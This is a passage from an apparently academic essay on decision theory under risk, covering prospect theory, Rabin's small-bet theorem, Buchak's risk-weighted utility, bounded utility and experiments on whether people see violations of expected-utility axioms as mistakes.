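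Without the ranking step, squaring each outcome's probability would lead to absurd choices. For example, a lottery might offer an even chance of $1 million or $1 million plus one cent. Squaring the probabilities gives each outcome a weight of a quarter, so the lottery would be worth only about half as much as a certain $1 million, although it never pays less. Rank-dependent weights avoid this problem because they always add up to 1.

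Anna's preferences don't fit an expected-utility function, but they do fit an ordinal utility function over lotteries, because the formula gives each lottery a single number. Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, defend preferences like hers as rational.

Squaring can't produce the common-ratio effect, however. It gives the 80 percent chance a weight of 0.64, compared with 1 for certainty, and it gives the 20 and 25 percent chances weights of 0.04 and 0.0625, which have the same ratio. We need a function that raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, such as

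w(p) = p^0.7 / (p^0.7 + (1 − p)^0.7).

This turns 80 percent into about 0.73, 25 percent into 0.32 and 20 percent into 0.27. Even if utility is just the amount of money, the 80 percent chance of $4,000 is then worth about $2,900, which is less than a certain $3,000. But the 20 percent chance of $4,000 is worth about $1,100, which is more than the 25 percent chance of $3,000, at about $950.

The rank-dependent formula has some support from budget experiments. Among the 46 Berkeley subjects who faced unequal odds, 33 fitted it at an efficiency of 0.9, compared with 18 who fitted expected utility. The rank-dependent formula is more flexible, so it should fit more people, but random choices would almost never fit it. With equal odds, the extra flexibility did not help it fit more people, because the same 30 of 47 fitted both theories.

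### Gains, losses and the starting point

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, people weight probabilities and also assign value to gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now, instead of to their total wealth. In a simple version, a gain of x dollars is worth √x and a loss of x dollars is worth −λ√x, where λ is greater than 1 so that losses count for more.

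This explains Anna's earlier pair of choices, which no utility function over wealth alone could fit. She took a certain gain of $100 over a coin toss for $200 or nothing, but preferred a coin toss to lose $200 or nothing over a certain loss of $100. If we use the stated probabilities without weighting them, the certain gain is again worth 10 and the toss for a gain 7.1, so she takes the certain gain. The certain loss is worth −10λ and the toss for a loss −7.1λ, so she takes the toss.

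Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight on losses loss aversion. Suppose Anna can win $150 or lose $100 on a coin toss. If each dollar lost counts as much as two dollars gained, the toss is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 200 = −25, so she refuses it. A utility function over wealth could produce this refusal only by bending sharply near the amount she has now, and the bend would have to move whenever her wealth changed. (The economist Matthew Rabin turned this difficulty into a theorem about small bets.)

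Loss aversion alone is compatible with an expected-utility function over gains and losses, since we used ordinary probabilities to average Anna's values. Probability weighting conflicts with expected utility however we describe the outcomes. But if reference points depend on wording, we can learn little about what Anna values from a function over gains and losses until we know how her options were described.

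Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. On average, doubling a gain made it only about 1.6 times as valuable. The average sensitivity to probability was 0.68, where 1 would mean taking probabilities at face value. People typically treated unlikely outcomes as more likely than they were, and likely ones as less likely. (The analysis left out loss aversion, which other researchers had recently reviewed.)

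These averages fit prospect theory, but the differences between studies are a problem for it. How experimenters asked about risk predicted the estimates better than any other feature of a study. For example, estimated utility functions were less curved when people filled in a list of choices than when they compared two options at a time. Imai and his co-authors could explain only about a fifth of the variation in how people weighted probabilities, even using the method and many other features. They point out that studies with different methods may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the method caused the difference. If it did, some of the curves that economists read as a person's attitude to money partly reflect the format of the questionnaire.

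### Noise and complexity

Some economists now suspect that people have trouble working out what lotteries are worth, rather than unusual attitudes to probability. Someone who is unsure how much a 10 percent chance differs from a 20 percent one may settle on an answer nearer the middle. If she treats 10 percent as roughly 20 and 90 percent as roughly 80, she will overvalue long shots and undervalue near-certainties, as prospect theory predicts, without wanting to give small chances extra weight.

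Imai and colleagues summarise several studies that support this idea. In 2021 Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford showed how imprecise perception of numbers could make people look risk-averse over small sums. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber reported in 2023 that people who were less sure of their answers were also less sensitive to changes in probability.

In 2024, Ryan Oprea removed the risk but kept the task complicated. For example, suppose ten of 100 boxes each contain $25 and the rest are empty. In the risky version, a person gets the contents of one box at random. In the riskless version, she gets the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Her attitude to risk can't affect the value of the second offer, yet Oprea found the same insensitivity to the proportions in tasks without risk. In a further study that year, he and Ferdinand Vieider let people see sample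 results from lotteries whose odds they already knew. The insensitivity disappeared, even though the samples added no information.

Oprea's comparison has a weakness, because similar answers can have different causes. A person who misunderstands the riskless offer may think she is pricing a gamble, or may pick a number near the middle because she is confused. Her answers would then resemble those of someone who understands a real gamble and dislikes the risk. The comparison is persuasive only if the pattern appears among people who clearly understand that the riskless offer involves no risk. The result with samples is better evidence that confusion affects the risky choices themselves.

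The Allais experiments also give the idea some support. In Conlisk's study, presenting the lotteries in stages reduced the share of people with the Allais pattern from 44 to 11 percent. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko suggest that stages make the problem easier, so people make fewer mistakes. But stages can also draw attention to the part of the lottery where the options differ and encourage people to ignore the rest. That would help them obey independence whether or not they had been confused before.

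Calling departures from expected utility "noise" explains them only if we can predict which errors people make and when. If confusion causes the Allais pattern, the pattern should fade when people practise, see sample outcomes, or answer questions that check their understanding. If it persists among people who clearly understand the lotteries, expected utility doesn't describe their preferences. They may, for example, knowingly put extra weight on a guarantee.

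## What is risk-neutral maximisation, and is there reason to follow it?

Someone whose choices fit an expected-utility function can still prefer $100 for certain to a coin toss for $200 or nothing. Expected utility theory requires her to rank lotteries by their average utility, but it doesn't specify how utility depends on money, lives or anything else. Risk-neutral maximisation is a stricter rule, which ranks lotteries by the average amount of some particular thing. Whether there is reason to follow it depends on what that thing is.

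### Neutral about what?

Suppose we can measure in units how good an outcome is for Ella, and her utility is the square root of the number of units. She can have 49 units for certain or a coin flip between 0 and 100. The flip gives 50 units on average, so someone risk-neutral about goodness would take it. But the flip's expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, while the 49 units have a utility of 7, so Ella takes the 49. She would turn down the flip for any certain amount above 25.

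| Risk-neutral about | Ranks lotteries by | Does expected utility theory require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Average number of dollars | No |
| Goodness | Average amount of goodness | No |
| Utility | Average utility | Yes, by the definition of utility |

Ella is risk-neutral about utility because we assign utilities so that their averages match her preferences. The same is true of every expected-utility maximiser, who can still be averse to risk in everything else. Maximising expected utility therefore doesn't imply maximising expected dollars or expected lives saved.

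We also can't infer much about someone's attitude to risks involving goodness from their caution about money. If a second million dollars would do Ben much less good than the first, he could be risk-neutral about goodness and still refuse to gamble his first million for an even chance of two million.

### Does utility measure goodness?

Some economists and philosophers also claim that a person's expected-utility function measures how good outcomes are for her, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that risk to a person's good is neither good nor bad in itself.

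Broome finds the hypothesis implausible on its face. He imagines that how good a person's day is depends only on how many hours she spends thinking about philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is just as good for her as a coin flip between two hours and none, but the certain hour could well be better. He thinks this implication is why expected utility theory fell into disrepute among economists in the early twentieth century.

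The case for the hypothesis starts with where Ella's units came from. We simply supposed that her three outcomes contained 0, 49 and 100 units of goodness. Plausibly, one improvement is larger than another because it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. If the middle outcome for certain is better for Ella than the coin flip, then dropping from the middle outcome to the worst counts for more than rising from the middle outcome to the best. We could conclude that the drop really is larger, and that the correct amounts of goodness are 0, 7 and 10.

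Broome calls this argument weak by itself, since the flip might be worse for Ella just because it is risky. He thinks the argument becomes much stronger if the same numbers also measure how one person's gains weigh against another's, as a theorem of Harsanyi's suggests.

The dispute may be partly about words. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves compares it to asking whether a cubic package "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the width, but a cube with twice the volume is only about 26 percent wider. Ordinary usage determines which package is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi could reasonably use utility to make it precise.

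However, making the term precise in this way doesn't help Ella decide what to choose. If we define amounts of goodness by her preferences among lotteries, she is risk-neutral about goodness whether she is bold or timid. If we measure goodness independently, for example by hours of pleasure, being risk-neutral would determine her choices, but we need a further reason to think she should be risk-neutral.

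### The St Petersburg game and Bernoulli's logarithm

The coin game that worried Cramer is known as the St Petersburg game. It pays one écu, then two, then four, and so on. Bernoulli's solution was to make utility the logarithm of a person's total wealth, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Going from 1,000 écus to 2,000 then adds as much utility as going from one million to two million.

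For a player with no other money, the game's expected utility is

¼ log 2 + ⅛ log 4 + 1⁄16 log 8 + … = log 2,

so the game is worth the same to him as two écus for certain. A player who already has 1,000 écus should value it at about six, because winning a few écus hardly changes what the next one is worth to him.

But a logarithm rises without limit, so larger prizes can bring the problem back. Suppose the prizes are 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before. The logarithm of the prize then doubles at each step while its probability halves, so the expected utility is infinite. We can build a game like this for any utility function with no upper bound.

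### Rabin's theorem

Bernoulli explained caution about money by saying that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. This explanation works well for large risks but badly for small ones. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, considers someone who would refuse a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximises the expected utility of wealth, and no dollar adds more utility than the one before, she must also refuse a coin flip to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large.

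To see why, we can divide her possible wealth into steps of $110. Her refusal means gaining $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. The $110 step just below her current wealth consists of that $100 and another $10 below it. Each dollar is worth at least as much to her as any dollar above it, so the whole step is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the $100. Each step is therefore worth at least 1.1 times as much as the step above it.

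Let the step just below her current wealth be worth 1. The steps above are worth at most 1/1.1, 1/1.1² and so on, and their total never exceeds 10, however many we add. The steps below are worth at least 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on. Nine of them cover $990 and are worth more than 13.5. So losing $1,000 would lower her utility by more than any gain could raise it.

One reply is that nobody refuses such a flip at every level of wealth. But wealthy people also turn down modest bets. *Anomalies in expected utility theory* reports that 71 percent of a bank's private wealth clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down a bet of this kind. Rabin also shows that refusing over a limited range of wealth is enough to imply implausible refusals of much better bets. Suppose someone refuses a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $125 whenever she has less than $100,000. When she has $90,000, she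 must also refuse a flip to lose $600 or gain $36 billion, even if every extra dollar above $100,000 is worth the same to her.

Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion. If each dollar lost counts as much as two dollars gained, Anna refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, but accepts one between losing $1,000 and gaining $3,000. Economists disagree about whether this preserves expected utility theory or replaces it, since the outcomes are now gains and losses rather than levels of wealth.

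We could also conclude that people are wrong to refuse the small bets. Rabin cites Arrow's 1971 result that anyone with a smooth utility function over wealth should accept a small enough stake in any bet with a positive average gain. The function is almost straight over small changes in wealth, so the person should be almost risk-neutral about them. Rabin's theorem shows that "small" includes stakes of hundreds of dollars, unless the person is absurdly cautious about large ones.

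Experimenters sometimes pay people in extra chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in cash, because an expected-utility maximiser should be exactly risk-neutral about such chances. Rabin points out that she should also be almost risk-neutral about $10 or $20 in cash, so the procedure is unnecessary if expected utility theory is true and unreliable if it is false.

### Many small bets

Small favourable bets look better in groups. In 1963 Samuelson discussed a colleague who was unwilling to take a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $200. As Rabin notes, a hundred such flips gain $5,000 on average, with about one chance in 2,300 of losing any money. A hundred flips have a hundred times the average gain of one flip, but the typical distance from the average is only ten times as large, because it grows with the square root of the number of flips.

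Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse one flip at every level of wealth she might reach must also refuse the hundred. Whatever she has won or lost after 99 flips, she would refuse the last one, so a hundred flips are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. Samuelson thought people like the hundred flips because they wrongly ignore small probabilities. Rabin thinks the small chance of loss is in fact negligible, and that the error in expected-utility theory is to explain the refusal of a single flip by the value of wealth. People often judge bets one at a time, so they may refuse the same flip on each of a hundred days but accept all hundred if offered them together.

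Charitable donors can use the same reasoning. Suppose 1,000 donors can each save one person for certain or fund a project with a 10 percent chance of saving 20. A donor who funds a project will probably save nobody. But if all 1,000 fund projects that succeed or fail independently, they will save about 2,000 people, and the chance that they save fewer than 1,000 is less than one in a million. Even someone who is quite risk-averse about the total number of lives saved should want each donor to fund a project.

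This is a good argument for acting almost risk-neutrally with a small share of a large cause, but it depends on the projects succeeding or failing independently. If they all rely on the same scientific idea, and the idea has a 10 percent chance of being right, there is a 90 percent chance that they save nobody. The argument also assumes that donors care about the total number of people saved. A donor who especially wants to have personally saved someone still has a reason to choose the certain option.

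### Betting the Earth

Pooling doesn't help when each bet risks everything. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. In the interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Cowen asked whether a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

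Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to be sure that the second Earth would double the value, since people might have colonised the place anyway. He never quite said that he would play, but when Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

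If the world starts with a value of 1, the results are as follows.

| Rounds played | Chance of having anything left | Value if anything is left | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

Each round multiplies the average by 1.02, so a person who is risk-neutral about this value always prefers to play one more. But she has no best plan for the whole game. Stopping after any fixed number of rounds is worse on average than stopping one round later, and never stopping is the worst plan of all, because she is then certain to lose everything eventually.

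Someone with a square-root utility function like Ella's would refuse even the first round, because the expected utility of playing is 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, while keeping the Earth we have gives a utility of 1. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function would refuse any chance of losing everything, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If they could choose their stake in a similar game with money, they would bet only 2 percent of their wealth each time.

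The exchange came up again after FTX collapsed and a court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a report that the judge described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". But the judge also said that the customers' funds were not his to use. That objection applies to anyone who takes other people's money, whatever they think about maximising expected value.

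### Caring about the spread

People can refuse a fair gamble for two quite different reasons. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* illustrates them with Alice and Bob, who both prefer $50 for certain to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather have the guarantee. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only by assuming that each of them values the second $50 less than the first, which is false of Bob.

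Buchak thinks Bob can be perfectly rational. She argues that a person pursuing her goals must judge how much she values each outcome and how likely it is, but these judgements don't tell her how to trade a guarantee against a chance of something better. Under expected utility theory, every rational person must make that trade by averaging the values of the outcomes, weighted by probability. Buchak would let people choose how to make it, much as they choose their own goals.

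Her theory values a gamble with two outcomes as

utility of the worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse),

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r gives the weight that the person puts on that chance. (For more outcomes, it becomes the rank-dependent formula.) If Bob squares probabilities, a coin flip between utilities of 0 and 100 is worth 0 + ¼ × 100 = 25, instead of 50. We can think of him as imagining that he plays each gamble twice and keeps the worse result. He gets 100 only if both flips come up heads, which happens a quarter of the time.

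Ella also values a coin flip between 0 and 100 at 25, so we can't tell from that value alone whether someone has a curved utility function or an aversion to spread. Their values differ for a flip between 64 and 100. Ella averages the square roots of the prizes, 8 and 10, to get 9, so she values the flip at 81. Bob values it at 64 + ¼ × 36 = 73.

Buchak's theory also seems to avoid the problem Rabin's theorem raises. If Bob's utility is just his wealth, he values a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $110 at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −$47.50, so he refuses it however rich he is. But he accepts a coin flip to lose $1,000 if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

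Buchak's theory can justify Bob's refusal of the small flip only if the rest of his wealth is certain. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, depending on his investments. If he applies the same formula to his total wealth, including the flip, the flip makes him better off by almost $5, and he should accept it. The flip raises his average wealth and hardly affects the spread. Most people's future wealth is uncertain, so the theory can justify their refusal of small bets only if they judge those bets separately from the rest of their wealth.

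Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, objects that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, so we don't need a new one. One way is to add regret to the outcomes, as we did with Clara's losing ticket. But Bob may sincerely say that he dislikes the gamble as a whole and wouldn't feel any worse about the $0. Adding regret would then keep the averaging rule but misstate his reason. Other critics argue that someone with Bob's preferences can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves him worse off.

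Bob's preferences seem coherent. If he wants a guarantee and understands how much he gives up on average to get it, I can't see that he is mistaken about his goals or the odds. A critic needs an argument for maximising the average that doesn't already assume the spread of outcomes is irrelevant. Pooling provides one only when there are many independent bets.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Aversion to spread doesn't protect anyone from extreme long shots. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the possible life ten times as long and reduces its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps,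 the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of surviving the night.

Each swap multiplies the average number of years by 9.99, so someone who is risk-neutral about years accepts them all. If Ella's utility is the square root of the number of years, she accepts them all too, because each one roughly triples her expected utility. Bob also accepts them all, because squaring 0.999 gives about 0.998, and getting ten times as many years easily outweighs that small drop.

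Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to rank such gambles has at least one of three uncomfortable features: it is reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless theory gives up any certain good for a tiny chance of a vast enough payoff. A timid theory sometimes refuses an increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability. Expected-utility maximisers are timid if their utility has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't.

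The simple rule of ignoring very small probabilities gives results that depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years can also be described as a tiny chance of each of countless slightly different decades. If we then ignore every chance below some threshold, we may ignore the whole offer.

The alternative is to bound utility. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is n/(n + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A thousand lives have a utility of 0.5, so a thousand for certain is better than any chance below 50 percent of any number of lives. Someone with this utility function would refuse the devil's later swaps, and no St Petersburg game would have infinite value for her.

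But her bounded function can lead to strange choices. Beckstead and Thomas point out that timid theories make our decisions depend on distant events that we can't affect. Suppose a remote galaxy has a 10 percent chance of containing a million happy people, and is otherwise empty. We can choose between two machines. The first creates a million happy lives here with a probability of 0.1 percent, and works only if the galaxy is empty. The second creates a trillion happy lives here with a probability of 10 percent, and works only if the galaxy is inhabited.

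The second machine offers a million times as many lives and a hundred times the chance of success. But a million lives already have a utility of about 0.999, so the trillion can add at most 0.001, and the second machine's expected benefit is at most 0.0001. The first machine's expected benefit is about 0.001, ten times as much. The bounded function therefore ranks the first machine higher, because of people in another galaxy whom neither machine affects.

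There are two ways to defend the bound. One is to say that goodness has a limit, so that further happy lives eventually add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this for many goods, and doubt even more that extra years of suffering eventually stop making things much worse. The other is to say that goodness has no limit but utility does, which means rejecting Bernoulli's hypothesis and accepting extreme risk aversion when the stakes are very large.

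Unbounded utility has another problem besides the devil's bargain. The St Petersburg game, with prizes that double in utility, has a higher expected utility than any prize Anna could win. So she knows before the first toss that, whatever she wins, she would rather give it back and play again.

Which side we take makes little difference for most decisions. If we replace the 1,000 in the bounded function with ten billion, the function is almost a straight line for choices involving a few thousand lives, and someone who uses it will rank those choices almost exactly as a risk-neutral person would. But expected utility theory doesn't tell us where to put the limit, and wherever we put it, some choices with larger stakes will look as strange as the choice between the two machines.

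## When people break the axioms, do they think they made a mistake?

No expected-utility function fits Anna's choices of A and D in the Allais problem, but one might still fit what she values. She may have wanted to obey independence and not noticed that she had broken it, just as a driver can take the wrong exit by mistake. One way to find out is to show her the conflict and ask whether she would like to change anything.

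### Savage and Allais

Savage had this experience himself. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais put his problem to him, and Savage gave the usual answers, which his own theory forbids. He later laid the prizes out on 100 numbered tickets, as we did earlier, and looked only at the eleven where the options differ. On those eleven he preferred the smaller prize for certain to a ten-in-eleven chance of the larger one, so he switched from D to C. In his 1954 book he wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car for over $2,000 who is tempted to add a radio because the extra cost seems trifling, but then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

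Allais thought there was no mistake to correct. In his view, a sensible person can care about a lottery as a whole, and may give up a lot for security when a certain outcome is available. Option A's guarantee depends on all 100 tickets, so someone who looks at only eleven of them misses what made A attractive.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem, then showed each person an argument against their choice. Those who had broken the independence axiom read Savage's argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. When everyone chose again, few people changed their answers, and the Allais pattern was still the most common. But the prizes were imaginary, and 29 people are too few for firm conclusions.

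The economists Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the experiment with real money and 147 people. At first, 87 people obeyed independence and 60 broke it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 changed their choices to obey it. But 33 of the 87 began to break it after reading Allais's argument, so the total number of violations hardly changed. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) interpret these results as confirming the 1974 result.

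In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, more than half of the 60 people who broke independence changed their minds after hearing one argument, and so did more than a third of the people who obeyed it. If a change of mind showed that the first choice was a mistake, then many people were mistaken to obey independence too, but it may just mean that the argument was persuasive.

The arguments did change how people broke independence. At first, the Allais pattern and its reverse were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. The reverse has no well-known argument in its favour, and people seem more willing to give up a violation when they can't see a reason for it.

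### Letting a rule choose

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they wanted to follow an axiom before showing them any choices that broke it. The 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. The experimenters presented each axiom as a rule, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant chose black over grey and grey over white, the experimenters would choose black over white for them. Participants could accept the rule or make the last choice themselves, and their decision could affect what they earned. People usually dislike having others choose for them, so accepting a rule is some evidence that they approve of it.

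Three of the axioms were transitivity, independence and dominance. The other three were:

- **Irrelevant alternatives:** someone who picks a lottery from a set of three also picks it when only one of the others is available.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both with something else doesn't change which one she chooses.
- **Consistency:** someone who chooses one lottery over another does so again the next time.

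People might accept any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chose black over grey and grey over white would get white rather than black.

Participants then answered 33 questions about lotteries, many of them picked because they tend to produce violations. Whenever someone's answers conflicted with an axiom she had accepted, she saw the two side by side. She could change her answers, drop the axiom, do both or do neither. The last three columns of the table show how people responded to these conflicts. Some rows don't add up to 100 percent because a few people did something else, such as changing their answers in a way that still broke the axiom.

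| Axiom | Accepted it | Accepted its opposite | Changed answers | Dropped axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

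People who had accepted an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 468 conflicts, people changed their answers 47 percent of the time, dropped the axiom 13 percent of the time and left the conflict unresolved 37 percent of the time. When their answers conflicted with one of the opposite rules, they changed their answers only 20 percent of the time and dropped the rule 35 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

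The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Someone can accept a rule in general and still want to make an exception. But this seems unlikely for dominance, as one of the questions in Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix shows:

| Option | Chances and prizes |
|---|---|
| First | 85% chance of $9.75, 5% chance of $9, 10% chance of $1.25 |
| Second | 90% chance of $9.75, 5% chance of $1.50, 5% chance of $1.25 |

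The second option is the same as the first, except that the $9 is raised to $9.75 and half of the 10 percent chance of $1.25 becomes a chance of $1.50. Yet about 60 percent of the people who had accepted dominance chose the first option. Of these 59 people, 27 left the conflict unresolved even after the experimenters had pointed it out. It's hard to see what they liked about the first option. They may not have understood the explanation or may have been tired. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, and the share of conflicts they left unresolved rose from 33 percent at the first opportunity to 65 percent at the last.

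People were also reluctant to revise choices that showed the common-ratio effect. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to choose between $10 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $13.50, and then between a 25 percent chance of $10 and a 20 percent chance of $13.50. Of the 37 people who had accepted the independence axiom but broke it in these choices, 11 changed their choices to fit the axiom, four gave up the axiom, and 21 left the conflict unresolved.

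### Which violations do people correct?

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of the independence axiom online with 500 people. Three-quarters accepted the axiom and a quarter accepted its opposite. But people who broke the axiom changed their answers to fit it in 31 percent of cases, and people who broke the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that rule just as often. Some of these people may have been going along with a rule they had already accepted.

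Participants also took a test made up of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. When below-average scorers had broken independence, they changed their answers in 36 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. For above-average scorers the figures were 27 and 30 percent. If independence were a principle that people recognise once they think carefully, we might expect the better scorers to defend it more often. (Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this correlation is open to several interpretations.)

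*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data by comparing each axiom with its opposite. People were clearly more willing to change their answers to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. This doesn't show that people violate the other four deliberately. For example, people corrected most of their violations of consistency, but too few had accepted its opposite to allow a useful comparison.

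Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, and published their analysis plan in advance. This time 78 percent accepted the axiom. People who had accepted and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The laboratory figures, calculated the same way, were 71 and 17 percent, so the difference online was in the same direction but much smaller.

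51 percent of the online participants accepted the opposite rule, which gives people a lottery they have just turned down. Many of them probably misunderstood the rule or weren't paying attention, so the small number of corrections is weak evidence that people break the axiom on purpose.

Bayle and colleagues suggest two explanations for the results on independence. People may reject the axiom, or it may be too complicated for them to see that they have broken it. We can't tell from the experiments which is right, because people can leave their answers unchanged whether they don't understand the conflict or don't mind it.

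### An experiment that found the opposite

Herweg and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Bonn and found that most of the violations they could classify were intentional. They tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a form of consistency that requires people to treat lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes alike. They didn't offer opposite rules, and they called the axioms "choice assistants".

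They also showed people what each lottery would pay if the other one did well. Here is one of their pairs:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery dominates the second. Both give a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent. But someone who takes the first lottery may end up with nothing and know she could have had €30. She might choose the second to avoid that regret.

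On average, 61 percent of the 237 participants accepted a given axiom, ranging from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence. Everyone could then revise all their decisions, whether or not these conflicted. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. About 70 percent of the cases they could classify were intentional. A conference abstract, *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, also reports weaker support for the axioms than Nielsen and Rehbeck found. But it describes the same design and seems to be an early report of this experiment, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

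Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to resolve conflicts only between their choices and axioms they had accepted, which leaves out anyone who rejected an axiom and broke it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues included those people, but they also counted a violation as intentional if someone had initially rejected the axiom, perhaps without understanding it, and then changed nothing. Among people who had initially accepted the axiom, the share of intentional violations was about 30 percentage points lower for each axiom.

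| Axiom | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only those who first accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) wrote that their findings also held under Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of analysis. But in the 2026 figures, the choice of method appears to make a large difference.

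Presentation may matter too. An axiom probably looks more sensible beside an opposite rule, and Herweg and colleagues think this raised the acceptance rates in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. They also tried listing each lottery's prizes and chances without showing which prizes went together. None of the 112 people who saw these lists chose a dominated lottery, whereas 52 percent of the main group did at least once. The lists may have removed a reason for regret, or just made the better lottery easier to spot. But the lists made little difference to the share of intentional violations for the other three axioms.

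In these experiments, the evidence that violations are mistakes is stronger for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives than for independence. This supports the claim that people want to keep to a single ranking of their options, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they want to maximise expected utility.

### Did people understand the choice?

We could also look for mistakes by checking whether people understood their options. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others in experiments with more than 4,000 people. It applies all three to the common-ratio effect and to caution about small bets.

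The check on understanding gave no sign that either pattern was a mistake. The second method treats low confidence in a choice as a sign of error, and its results suggested that people who *didn't* show these patterns were making mistakes. The third method, Oprea's, looks for the same patterns in similar tasks without risk. Its results suggested that both patterns were mistakes, but the patterns in these tasks became much weaker when people understood that there was no risk. This supports the worry that some of Oprea's subjects thought they were pricing real gambles.

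Low confidence was also a poor guide to error. People often said they weren't confident because they might not win, even if they thought they had chosen well. The check on understanding missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in the tasks without risk, where some answers are objectively wrong, since a person can understand her options and still choose badly.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could show that someone had the wrong goal if she understood her options and chose the best one by her own standards. Working out what her goal was is a related problem.

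### Any choices fit any preferences

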